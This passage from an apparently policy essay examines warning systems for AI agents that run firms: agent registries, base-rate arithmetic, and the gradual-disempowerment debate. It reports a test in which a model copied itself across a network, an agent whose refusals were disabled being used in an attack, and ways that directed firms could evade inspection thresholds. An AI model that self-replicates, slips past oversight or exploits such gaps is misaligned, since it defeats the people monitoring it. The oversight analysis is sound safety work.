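4. The software records its decision, the version of the mandate it used and the name of anyone who gave approval.

This registry would list the AI agents themselves, unlike the A-corp registry, which would list the companies they run. The owner's mandate might let the purchasing agent buy steel for farm machinery and require her approval for any other material. If an outsider tried to use the agent to buy steel for gun barrels, the order would go to her for approval.

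She might still approve it unread. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system would record such an approval but not prevent it. In case 2, where the owner approves everything unread, the log could mislead a warning system because it would be full of decisions in her name.

Case 4 would also be difficult. An agent with ambiguous ownership could not register, and one cut off from its principal would eventually lose its authority, but the invented company's agents have a known owner and current credentials. They could pursue an unwanted aim within their mandate indefinitely, and a broad mandate would allow them to do a lot.

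Privacy settings could hide the patterns a warning system most needs to detect. Firms could choose an encrypted mode in which the system that compares their records has no access to the content of their dealings. Blycha and colleagues say that the system could not then detect a pattern across many firms if it appeared only in that content. For example, if forty factories each made one part of the same weapon, every transaction might pass its own check.

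Unregistered agents would remain outside the system, although registered firms could refuse to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials. The testers had made breaking in trivial, so the result shows that a model can copy itself but is weak evidence of how well it could defeat real security.

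The proposal has no results yet. A simulation comparing harm with and without the system is still running. Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols, is also their steward for now, and a government that relied on them would probably want an independent body to take over that role. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether frameworks for agent identity would work at scale, and that still seems right.

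### Ten firms among fifty thousand

Even a good test of direction would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous firms were rare. In a hypothetical example, AI agents run 50,000 firms, and someone or something directs 10 of them towards a dangerous purpose. A test catches 90% of the dangerous firms and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. Inspectors could test every firm, or only the 500 with equipment that could do serious harm.

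| | Test all 50,000 firms | Test 500 firms with significant assets |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous firms tested | 10 | 10, if none falls below the threshold |
| True alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Other firms tested | 49,990 | 490 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9 of 509, or 1.8% | 9 of 14, or about 65% |

The accuracy of the test is the same in both columns. In general, if a test catches a share s of dangerous firms and raises false alarms at a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are true is

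sD / (sD + fN),

where D is the number of dangerous firms tested and N is the number of others. Screening helps by reducing N from 49,990 to 490.

If each alarm took an inspector two weeks to investigate, testing every firm would create about 20 years of work for one inspector, compared with about 28 weeks for testing 500 firms. Without screening, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,550 for half the alarms to be true.

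Testing the 509 firms again could also improve the result. If the second test were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about 8 true alarms and 5 false ones. That is nearly as good as screening by assets, and it would still cover small firms. But the errors would probably be related, because a firm that set off the first test by honestly changing its product would likely set off the second for the same reason.

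These figures support using capability to choose which firms to examine, then testing direction at those firms, and using ownership records to find out where to send an order. This depends on the 10 dangerous firms being among the 500. If only four were, about 42% of the alarms would still be true, so inspectors might think the system was working well even though six of the dangerous firms had never been tested.

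Someone who knew the threshold could stay below it by spreading capacity over many firms. Suppose inspectors examine only firms with at least 100 machine tools, and an outsider directs 200 workshops with 20 machines each. The outsider can use 4,000 machines, but no workshop is large enough to be inspected. If each workshop also has a different owner, ownership records would not connect them.

Inspectors could instead group firms that seem to share a director and add up what each group could do. It would be hard to decide which links should count. If inspectors grouped all the firms that use the same AI model, a popular developer might appear to direct 10,000 factories when it merely had many customers. It would be stronger evidence if the firms shared a parent agent, had the same unusual standing instructions, or made parts that all ended up at one address. Inspectors would need information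 about small firms to find these links, so screening could no longer exempt those firms entirely.

### How many dangerous firms to expect

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the assumption that 10 firms are dangerous. If 1,000 were, the same test would produce 900 true alarms out of 1,390, or 65%, without any screening. Nobody knows the real number, and researchers disagree about whether a warning system should focus on individual firms at all.

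Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system deliberately seizing power. In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need human work. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that let AI decide more. As employers need people less, strikes lose force, and people who earn less have less influence as consumers. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

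Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain wealthy but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Economic growth might hide this change. If they are right, a search for 10 dangerous firms could miss the problem, because every firm might have a satisfied owner and make lawful products while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

They would therefore measure the whole economy, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. Both measures concern direction, but officials could estimate them without accusing any firm. For instance, if owners answered honestly, a random survey of 1,000 of the 50,000 firms could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share whose owners approve most decisions without reading them. Finding 10 particular firms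 would require information about nearly all 50,000.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the concern is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people can stop even very capable AI from acquiring too much of it. They accept that requiring a human to approve every action usually leads the human to approve without real review, or lets a less careful competitor win. They prefer audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and access rules that give each system only what it needs for its task.

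Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will do most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They recognise that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety, but argue that regulation can stop this by making companies bear the costs. They give American meatpacking, mining and aviation as examples.

This argument is persuasive about mistakes that cost a firm money, but less so about a factory that switches from tractor parts to weapon parts at the same profit, because its owner would have no financial reason to object. Regulators would have to step in, and someone would first have to notice the change. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they agree that a company powerful enough to do catastrophic damage before going out of business would be a serious problem.

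Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have kept to this view in 2026. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from May about whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". The title of a July essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur mentions the risk of "enterprise lock-in", which is close to the problem of an owner who can't afford to replace her agents.

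Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes the loss of influence worse, and that they leave out the resistance and conflict this loss would probably provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer that the pressures in one part of society spill over into the others. But Jedlička is right that strikes, new laws and political movements could change the course of events. Even so, he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious disruption.

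The incidents of summer 2026 have not settled the argument. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, fears that losing control of AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and its *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) cites the incidents as support. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concludes that agents are not inherently uncontrollable and that companies should govern them with authorisation, logging and identity controls.

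The attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence about ordinary businesses because, according to Elcomsoft, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agent's refusals to do harmful cyber work. Narayanan and Kapoor probably describe most firms today better than Kulveit and colleagues do. But a warning system is meant to catch the exceptions, and its designers can't assume these will stay rare as agents take over more decisions.

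### Privacy, trade secrets and false accusations

Tracking ownership intrudes least, since many companies already have to disclose their shareholders. A record of a firm's capabilities could reveal more, because a rival who learned that a manufacturer had just ordered machines for larger parts could guess which market it planned to enter.

Tracking direction would reveal the most about a firm's private business. To see whether the aim of the invented company's agents had changed, an inspector might need to read their instructions, which could include prices, customers' names and the lowest offer the owner would accept. Chan and colleagues warn that records of an agent's activity could identify its user even if the agent's ID did not include a name, and that governments could force AI companies to reveal who their users are. An inspector could leave most of this information with the firm and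 ask for it only after an alarm, but would then be less likely to spot a pattern across many firms.

False accusations could harm firms even if officials never punished anyone. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A parts maker could fail in a similar way if an alarm leaked, its suppliers stopped deliveries and its bank withdrew credit. In the unscreened example, the test is right about 99% of innocent firms but still wrongly flags about 500. If one in ten of those lost its business as a result, 50 innocent firms would close.

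Chan and colleagues also worry that an attacker could use someone else's ID, and that the innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show what had happened. They say that IDs should not be the only evidence in an investigation. The same rule would suit a warning system. An alarm alone could justify a visit, but freezing a bank account would require other evidence.

The system would also need to protect its own records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. A central list of who can change the agents' instructions at the 500 best-equipped firms would be even more useful to an attacker, because it would show whose passwords to steal.
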